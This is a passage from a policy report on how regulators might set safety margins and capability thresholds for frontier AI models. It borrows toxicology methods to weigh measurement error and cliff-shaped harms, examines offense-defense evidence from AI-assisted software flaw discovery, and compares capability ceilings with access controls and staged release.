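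The first uses the curves from the start of this report, B = 10c − 0.5c² and H = 0.1c³, with a turning point at 4.34. Suppose a regulator sets the line at a measured level m and developers build right up to it. True capability scatters symmetrically around m, with a standard deviation of s. (If scores scatter around the true capability instead, the regulator first has to convert them into best estimates.) Average net benefit is then

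10m − 0.5(m² + s²) − 0.1(m³ + 3ms²)

and it is greatest where

10 − m − 0.3m² − 0.3s² = 0

| Error s | Best line m | Average net benefit at the best line | Average net benefit with the line at 4.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.34 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| 1 | 4.26 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 18.8 | 18.6 |

The error lowers the best line because harm grows faster and faster. Suppose the line is at 4.34 and true capability is equally likely to be 2 units higher or lower. Harm grows at a rate of 12.1 per unit of capability at 6.34 and 1.6 at 2.34, for an average of 6.9, compared with 5.7 without error. Benefit still grows at an average rate of 5.7, because its growth rate falls in a straight line and the two errors cancel out. Since harm now grows faster than benefit at 4.34 on average, a slightly lower line is better.

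If net benefit fell equally fast on both sides of its peak at 4.34, the line would need no margin. Overshooting by 2 units would reduce net benefit as much as undershooting by 2, so the best line would stay at 4.34. Measurement error justifies a margin only if the regulator also has some reason to think that overshooting is worse.

The margin also helps little here. An error of 2 reduces net benefit by 7.2 units if the regulator ignores it. The best margin recovers only 0.2 of those units, while a better test could recover far more.

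### The best margin when harm begins at a cliff

Harm might instead begin suddenly, for example if an attack becomes possible only when a model can complete the last step. Suppose a model does no harm up to a level T but causes a loss of K if its true capability is any higher. Lowering the line by one unit gives up a benefit of b. The calculation has to assume an upper limit on capability, because otherwise the benefit would eventually exceed any fixed loss.

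If the errors follow a normal distribution, lowering the line is worthwhile as long as the reduction in expected loss exceeds b. The best margin below T is

margin = s × √(2 ln(K / (b × s × √(2π))))

where ln is the natural logarithm. With b = 5 and s = 1, the margin is 2.04 for a loss of 100 and 2.96 for a loss of 1,000. These margins leave a 2.1 percent and a 0.15 percent chance that a model at the line is really over the cliff. If K is below about 12.5, the formula has no solution, because the loss is too small to justify stopping short.

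| Loss K | Margin with s = 1 | Margin with s = 2 | Margin with s = 1 and more frequent extreme errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.04 | 3.33 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.96 | 5.43 | 3.21 |
| 10,000 | 3.66 | 6.92 | 5.89 |

If measurement errors are normally distributed, making a catastrophe 100 times as bad only about doubles the margin needed. People who disagree widely about how bad a catastrophe would be could therefore still roughly agree on where to draw the line. Doubling the measurement error also roughly doubles the margin.

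This is less true if large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies. The last column uses a distribution with the same standard deviation but fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). The margin then grows much faster as the loss increases. Large errors in AI testing may well be common, because a new tool or a bigger token budget can suddenly reveal an ability that earlier tests missed.

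The formula also assumes that scores are right on average. If weak elicitation makes every model look 2 units less capable than it is, the regulator has to add those 2 units to the margin. Uncertainty about T, the location of the cliff, increases the total error. If the capability estimate has an error of 1 and the estimate of T has an independent error of 2, the combined error is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24.

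With an error of 2, the best margin is 0.34 on the smooth curve and between 3 and 7 at the cliff. The shape of the harm curve near the line therefore matters most in these examples, and it is also the hardest thing to observe.

### The case for simpler rules

A regulator could avoid these calculations by using a fixed safety factor, as toxicologists do when they divide a dose by 100 to set a safe limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests setting some thresholds halfway to the level of a human expert, especially for models whose weights a company plans to publish. It argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds because data are scarce and the worst harms are severe.

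A fixed factor is easy to check and hard to manipulate, because a company can't win a higher limit by arguing that the loss K is smaller than the regulator thinks. But it doesn't adjust when the stakes or the quality of the test change. Suppose the cliff is at level 10 and the regulator always sets the line at 5. The table shows the sum of the benefit given up and the expected loss that remains.

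| | Total cost with the line at 5 | Total cost with the best line |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 100, error of 1 | 25.0 | 12.3 |
| Loss of 1,000, error of 2 | 31.2 | 30.5 |

The fixed factor is twice as expensive as necessary in the first case and nearly ideal in the second. A regulator who can't tell which case applies may still prefer the fixed factor to a formula with invented inputs.

Worst-case rules are based on what would happen if the estimate were badly wrong. In a mild version, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also describes, a model passes only if the upper end of its confidence interval is below the threshold. The resulting margin depends on measurement error but not on how large the loss would be. With a 95 percent interval and a standard error of 1, it is always 1.96. That is close to the best margin for a loss of 100, but for a loss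 of 1,000 it gives a total expected loss of 34.8, compared with 16.3 at the best margin. A model that barely passes with the customary 95 percent interval still has a 2.5 percent chance of being over the threshold, which is too high if the loss would be severe enough.

Stricter versions choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely that outcome is. This makes the most sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities and society could not recover from the loss. Expected values can then be a poor guide, because later gains can't make up for the loss. But it is hard to decide which outcomes to consider. A normal distribution has no largest error, so someone has to choose a cutoff, and a sufficiently pessimistic regulator would allow nothing. Strict limits can also have terrible worst cases, such as a pandemic that a better model would have helped to stop.

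Dutch nuclear regulators use a rule that is stricter than expected value but still allows for probability. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest acceptable probability per year | Expected deaths per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

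Under one safety rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. A similar rule for AI would give extra weight to catastrophes without treating every conceivable one as certain.

European law leaves the choice of method to companies. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires companies that sign it to describe their safety margins in a report on each model, and to list the foreseeable conditions in which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Companies could meet the safety margin requirement with a fixed factor, a confidence bound or a calculated margin. Regulators could learn a lot by comparing the reports, especially if companies had to state the loss and measurement error they assumed.

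### When is better measurement worth the wait?

A more accurate test allows a smaller margin and so a more useful model, but people lose the model's benefits while they wait for the test. Suppose a line will last 24 months before newer models make it obsolete. The regulator can set it now, with an error of 2, or keep the model off the market until a better test cuts the error to 1. The cliff is at level 10, and all amounts are yearly.

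| Harm | Net benefit with an error of 2 | Net benefit with an error of 1 | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 18.8 | 24.0 | 5.2 months |
| Cliff with a loss of 100 | 28.6 | 37.7 | 5.8 months |
| Cliff with a loss of 1,000 | 19.5 | 33.7 | 10.1 months |

With the larger cliff, for example, 24 months at 19.5 a year is worth about as much as 14 months at 33.7, so a delay of up to 10 months is worthwhile. The longest worthwhile delay shrinks in proportion if the line becomes obsolete sooner. If the line lasts only 12 months, even the most dangerous case justifies a delay of only about five months, barely enough time to plan and run another eight-week laboratory trial.

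The regulator could set a strict provisional line instead of keeping the model off the market. People could use a weaker or more restricted version during the tests, and the regulator could raise the line afterward. In the example with the larger cliff, people would get 19.5 units a year while they waited, and a better test would then be worth up to 14 more units a year. Starting with a lax line and tightening it later is much riskier, because nobody can recall published weights.

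Toxicologists have studied this trade-off because thousands of chemicals have little or no safety data. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) includes the cost of delay when comparing tests. In an earlier set of examples, *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* found that making a test five times cheaper made a testing program about five times more cost-effective. When decision-makers had a short time horizon, making the test five times faster improved cost-effectiveness many times more than that. AI regulators have a very short time horizon, so a rough test that takes a week may be worth more to them than a precise one that takes a year.

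More precise tests of the models are also of limited use if nobody knows where the danger begins. For the cliff with a loss of 100, an error of 1 in measured capability and an error of 2 in the cliff's location together cause a loss of 23.4 units. A perfect test of capability would reduce that only to 21.4, but perfect knowledge of the cliff's location would reduce it to 12.3. In that situation, a regulator should spend more on studying how attacks succeed and fail than on making the tests more precise.

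## Can a line on capability do the job alone?

A regulator who sets a safety margin on a capability scale assumes that capability behaves like a dose, a single quantity whose effects stay the same while the regulator studies them. This is roughly true of chemicals but much less true of AI models, and toxicologists have had to solve only some of the resulting problems.

### Where the comparison with a chemical breaks down

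Capability has many dimensions. Toxicologists have partly solved a similar problem, because people take in many chemicals at once. If several chemicals harm the body in the same way, an assessor can divide each exposure by its limit and add the results. Two chemicals, each at 60 percent of its limit, add up to 1.2, which is too much even though each would be acceptable alone.

Adding up scores for biology and autonomy in the same way could mislead a regulator, because abilities often multiply each other's effects. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, warns that agents may increasingly coordinate several specialized biological tools, from planning an experiment to running an automated laboratory. A model would need both biological knowledge and the ability to act to do much of this. Chemicals can interact too, and the best check is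 to test the mixture itself. AI testers can similarly test a model together with its tools, though they can't try every combination.

Attackers also adapt, which toxic molecules don't, so toxicology offers no method for handling it. Criminals look for the model or method that a rule leaves open, so a harm curve estimated before the rule may be wrong afterward. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company has caught with code, probably written with AI's help, for exploiting an unknown software flaw. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that hackers have since begun using teams of AI agents to speed up multistage attacks. The nearest medical parallel is antibiotic resistance, which doctors fight partly by holding some drugs in reserve.

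One release can expose everyone at once. Toxicologists use an uncertainty factor to protect sensitive people, but for AI misuse the most dangerous users matter most. Suppose 1 user in 10 million would use a model for a serious attack. A group of 1,000 vetted users would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a person, even if the vetting did nothing, while a billion users would include about 100.

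A release can also be impossible to undo. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), researchers found 8,427 control panels for an AI hacking tool on the internet, and 90 percent of them first appeared after the tool's removal from the code-sharing site GitHub. (The researchers counted internet addresses, so the number of users may be smaller.)

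The lack of data on the worst harms is a deeper problem. Toxicologists usually work downward from doses at which they have seen harm, while an AI regulator has to extrapolate upward to levels that nobody has observed. Drug researchers also work upward in a first human trial, starting with a small dose and raising it until side effects appear. That works when the early side effects are mild and show up quickly, but it would be a poor guide to a biological attack that takes years to prepare and gives no mild warning.

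Unlike a milligram of zinc, a model can become more capable after its release. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model found none of nine software bugs on its own and all nine with assistance. Drug regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, and can withdraw it if necessary. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also monitor the model and withdraw it. If the weights have been published, monitoring can still reveal a danger, but the company can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

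Finally, the harm curve shifts as society prepares, because new defenses can make a given AI capability less dangerous. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends investing in disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and better screening of DNA orders. If these measures work, a biology threshold that was right in 2026 will be too strict in 2030. Toxicology offers little help here beyond periodic review, because regulators revise chemical limits when they learn more, and human bodies don't usually become more resistant in the meantime.

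### Can harm fall again at higher capability?

If defenses improve along with attacks, harm may not keep rising as capability grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined how attackers' success changes when both sides of a conflict invest more. They concluded that in some conflicts growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

A border wall illustrates their intuition. A defender who can afford to wall off only half the border gets little protection, because the attacker goes around. With twice the money, the defender can wall off the whole border and get far more than twice the protection.

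Their main example for AI is the search for software flaws. Suppose a program contains N flaws, attackers find A of them and defenders find D. Defenders repair whatever they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed. If each side finds flaws at random, the expected number of usable flaws is

S = A × (1 − D/N)

The table shows S for a program with 100 flaws. Moving down a column means that both sides get better at searching.

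| Flaws attackers find | Usable flaws if defenders find half as many | If defenders find equally many | If defenders find twice as many, up to all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 8 |
| 25 | 21.9 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 25 | 0 |
| 75 | 46.9 | 18.8 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If attackers and defenders search equally, danger peaks when each side finds half the flaws, then falls to zero as both find the rest. The two sides mostly find different flaws at first, but later there are few left for attackers to find alone.

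This depends on defenders keeping up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that companies get the later gain only if they invest in defense. In the first column of results, where they invest too little, danger keeps rising from the top row to the bottom.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the two sides search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the basic pattern still holds under some more realistic assumptions. If both sides use similar AI tools, for instance, they may find the same flaws more often, which helps defenders. But in the long run, defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

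The pattern depends mainly on two conditions. The defense must work wherever it is in place, and the defender must eventually be able to put it everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the second condition, because interceptors get in one another's way. If one interceptor fires at each missile and stops it 80 percent of the time, 2 of 10 missiles get through, and so do 20 of 100. Damage then increases as both sides invest more.

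Defending against biological attacks may be more like missile defense than software security. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but a new vaccine must go through trials and then reach millions of people. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* suggests that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks to later research, so their software example is not evidence that the danger in biology will fall again.

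### What happened when defenders went first

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic kept the model from everyone else. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied public records of software flaws from 13 large American firms with access to the model. These firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese technology firms without access. Publishing a flaw can help attackers because many users are slow to install repairs, but Mosk found no sign that attackers used the additional flaws. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the American firms' flaws a month within three months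 of disclosure, both before and after the launch.

So defenders found many more flaws, but attacks neither rose nor fell. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited dropped, mainly because more flaws were disclosed. Mosk's counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but they are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives one explanation for why there was no fall. If the firms' software contains 100,000 flaws and they repair 10,000 at random, attackers lose only 10 percent of the flaws they could have used. Mosk could not have detected a change that small. He also notes that, before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the exploits they used in those months.

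Other evidence suggests that defenders are far from finding every flaw. Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the maintainer of the program radare2 describes repairing every flaw that OpenAI's tools had found, then receiving 372 more reports from a scanner that runs Mythos. He saw no false alarms among them. The number of flaws that can be found therefore seems to grow with the model's capability. Each new generation may give attackers fresh opportunities in software that defenders had already searched, which would delay the peak of the danger.

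Repair is another limit. By late May, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Some of the maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low number suspicious and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic had already addressed the low number, saying that most of the reports were recent and that developers usually get 90 days to respond.

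Mosk's later data are more reassuring about speed, since companies took no longer than before to repair the flaws in his sample. But the sample leaves out undisclosed flaws. A repair also protects only people who install it, so D in the formula should count the flaws that users have patched, which are far fewer than those defenders have found.

Glasswing is also only a partial test of the argument, because defenders had a model that attackers didn't. The harder test comes when both sides have comparable tools.

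### The cost of stopping early, and of going on

If harm rises and then falls as capability grows, a capability line at the first turning point blocks the later gain. The line holds back defenders as well as attackers, so both stay at the level where most of the flaws attackers find are ones defenders have missed. A regulator who has seen only the rising part of the curve also has no direct evidence that harm will ever fall.

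Even without the line, though, society still has to pass through the peak of danger to reach the other side. Suppose programmers introduce 100 flaws a year and each side finds 10 of them, which gives attackers 9 usable flaws a year. A permanent cap would hold that number at 9. Without a cap, suppose both sides improve steadily until, nine years later, each finds all 100 of that year's flaws. The table compares the total number of usable flaws with and without a cap over that period.

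| How the two sides improve | Years to reach safety | Usable flaws on the way | Usable flaws under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally, at the original pace | 9 | 162 | 81 |
| Equally, twice as fast | 4.5 | 81 | 40.5 |
| Defenders always find twice as many as attackers, who improve at the original pace | 4 | 37 | 36 |

In the first case, making up for the extra harm would take nine more years without any usable flaws. In the last case, the crossing causes almost no extra harm. Giving defenders a lead matters much more here than speed, and a single ceiling for everyone can't give them one.

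These totals treat all flaws as equally harmful. If one attack during the crossing could cause a catastrophe, later safety wouldn't make up for it. The case for crossing is therefore much better in software than in biology. Most damage in software is repairable, and defenses could plausibly reach full coverage.

A regulator may also have less choice than the table implies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models of 2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a country caps its own developers while others continue, attackers will still get capabilities above the cap, but that country's defenders may not.

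### Drawing the line around access

A regulator can decide who gets to use a model, in what order and with which materials, instead of deciding how capable it may be. Prescription drugs work in much the same way. A strong painkiller is too dangerous to sell freely and too useful to ban, so doctors decide who needs it and pharmacists control the supply.

Developers can limit a capability to verified users. Anthropic lets security professionals who pass a check use its models without some of the usual restrictions on hacking. Verification can also control access to the results instead of the model. The scanner that found the 372 flaws in radare2 sends private reports to approved projects, so maintainers get most of the defensive benefit without being able to use the model on other people's software.

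In a staged release, a developer first gives access to a small group, then widens it as defenses improve. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended access to about 150 more organizations in June. Drug trials also start small out of caution, but a staged release is partly meant to give the first group time to protect everyone else.

Axios' *The narrow slice of data that worries biosecurity experts* describes a proposal to restrict a small part of biological data, such as data that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, and leave the rest open. Approved scientists could still use the restricted data. The main concern is models trained directly on DNA, so the proposal would do less about general chatbots. It also can't recall data that people have already copied.

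Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialized companies, which can check whether a sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and whether the buyer has a good reason to want it. This screening works no matter which AI model an attacker used or whether it was stolen. But if 95 of 100 suppliers screen their orders, an attacker only has to find one of the other five. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* therefore argues for enforcing screening instead of relying on companies' assurances.

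CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* concludes that no single measure is enough. According to Axios's *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND reached a similar view and proposed nine measures aimed at different kinds of attackers.

### What can go wrong with access controls

A prescription requirement mainly protects the patient, who usually has no reason to get around it. Controls on AI protect other people from the user, so they are more like prescription requirements for drugs that people lie to get. Hostile governments are also better than most patients at producing false documents. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 10 of them are attackers. A check that catches 90 percent of attackers and wrongly rejects 5 percent of honest applicants would let in one attacker on average and turn away about 500 honest people.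 A stricter check would probably turn away more honest people.

Theft is worse for AI than for drugs because someone who copies a model's weights can run and share the model indefinitely, while a pharmacy thief gets a limited supply. Access controls therefore need strong security at the company and at every partner that holds sensitive results, such as a list of unpatched flaws.

Releasing a model's weights removes the controls altogether, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that open models are also cheap to run. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open model, it helped with hacking tasks without refusing. It was still well behind the best American models, so restricting those models did withhold some capability from attackers. But the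 restriction only delays attackers, and the length of the delay depends on competitors. Within weeks of Glasswing's launch, AISI published results for a second developer's model, which scored 71.4 percent on expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* accepts that restrictions buy time but argues that they target the wrong thing. The attackers governments worry about most, state-backed groups and organized criminals, can build good tools around a weaker model, and those tools then spread. If so, access controls mainly slow down less skilled attackers. That could still prevent a lot of harm, because simple attacks cause much of the estimated damage from cybercrime.

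The last objection is about fairness, and it affects safety too. Anthropic's rules exclude companies controlled from China and Russia, and independent researchers were not part of Glasswing. Mosk found that researchers who had specialized in the 13 firms' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there once they had to compete with Mythos, but found about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some of the benefit of restricted access therefore spread to firms that didn't have it.

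That is a lucky side effect and doesn't help everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns about countries whose enemies attack with the best models while their own defenders can't get them, because of price, a lack of computing power or another government's export decision. The American export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June showed how quickly access can end. Small hospitals and local governments in rich countries could be in a similar position. In the first table, they are in the column where defenders find half as many flaws as attackers and the danger keeps rising.

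### Why keep a capability line at all?

Companies and regulators still need a signal for when to start restricting access. Harm comes too late to serve as that signal, and the number of users is known only after release. Capability can be tested before release, if only roughly. A capability line may therefore work best as a trigger for other measures rather than as a ceiling.

A ceiling also has to be placed much more accurately than a trigger. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in harm if nobody acted, and acting prevents all of it. If crossing the line leads only to $10 million of extra testing and delay, acting is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1 percent. If crossing the line means banning a model that would bring $500 million in benefits if it were safe, acting is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds about 33 percent. A regulator can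 therefore set a trigger low and tolerate many false alarms.

The trigger can have several stages. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, regard training compute as the most suitable first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) agrees that compute is useful only as a filter. Regulators would then use capability tests to decide which models need access controls, and evidence about defenses to decide when to relax those controls. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts generally favored several types of threshold with different purposes but disagreed about the role of compute.

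A line written down in advance also gives outsiders something to check a company's decision against. They need this because a company with a product ready to sell has strong reasons to decide that the danger is acceptable. They had no such line when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

The main objection is that a threshold meant to trigger restrictions can become a permanent limit if nobody says how the restrictions end. A hacking threshold could, for example, allow wider release once users have installed fixes for 90 percent of the serious flaws the model found in a set of essential programs. The threshold also needs a review date. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that a threshold is necessary but will become obsolete, so lawmakers should make it quick and easy to update. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* similarly suggests that policymakers consider thresholds that change over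 time. Frequent updates give companies more chances to lobby for a weaker threshold, but a fixed one would gradually come to cover ordinary models, leaving the regulator less time for the dangerous ones.
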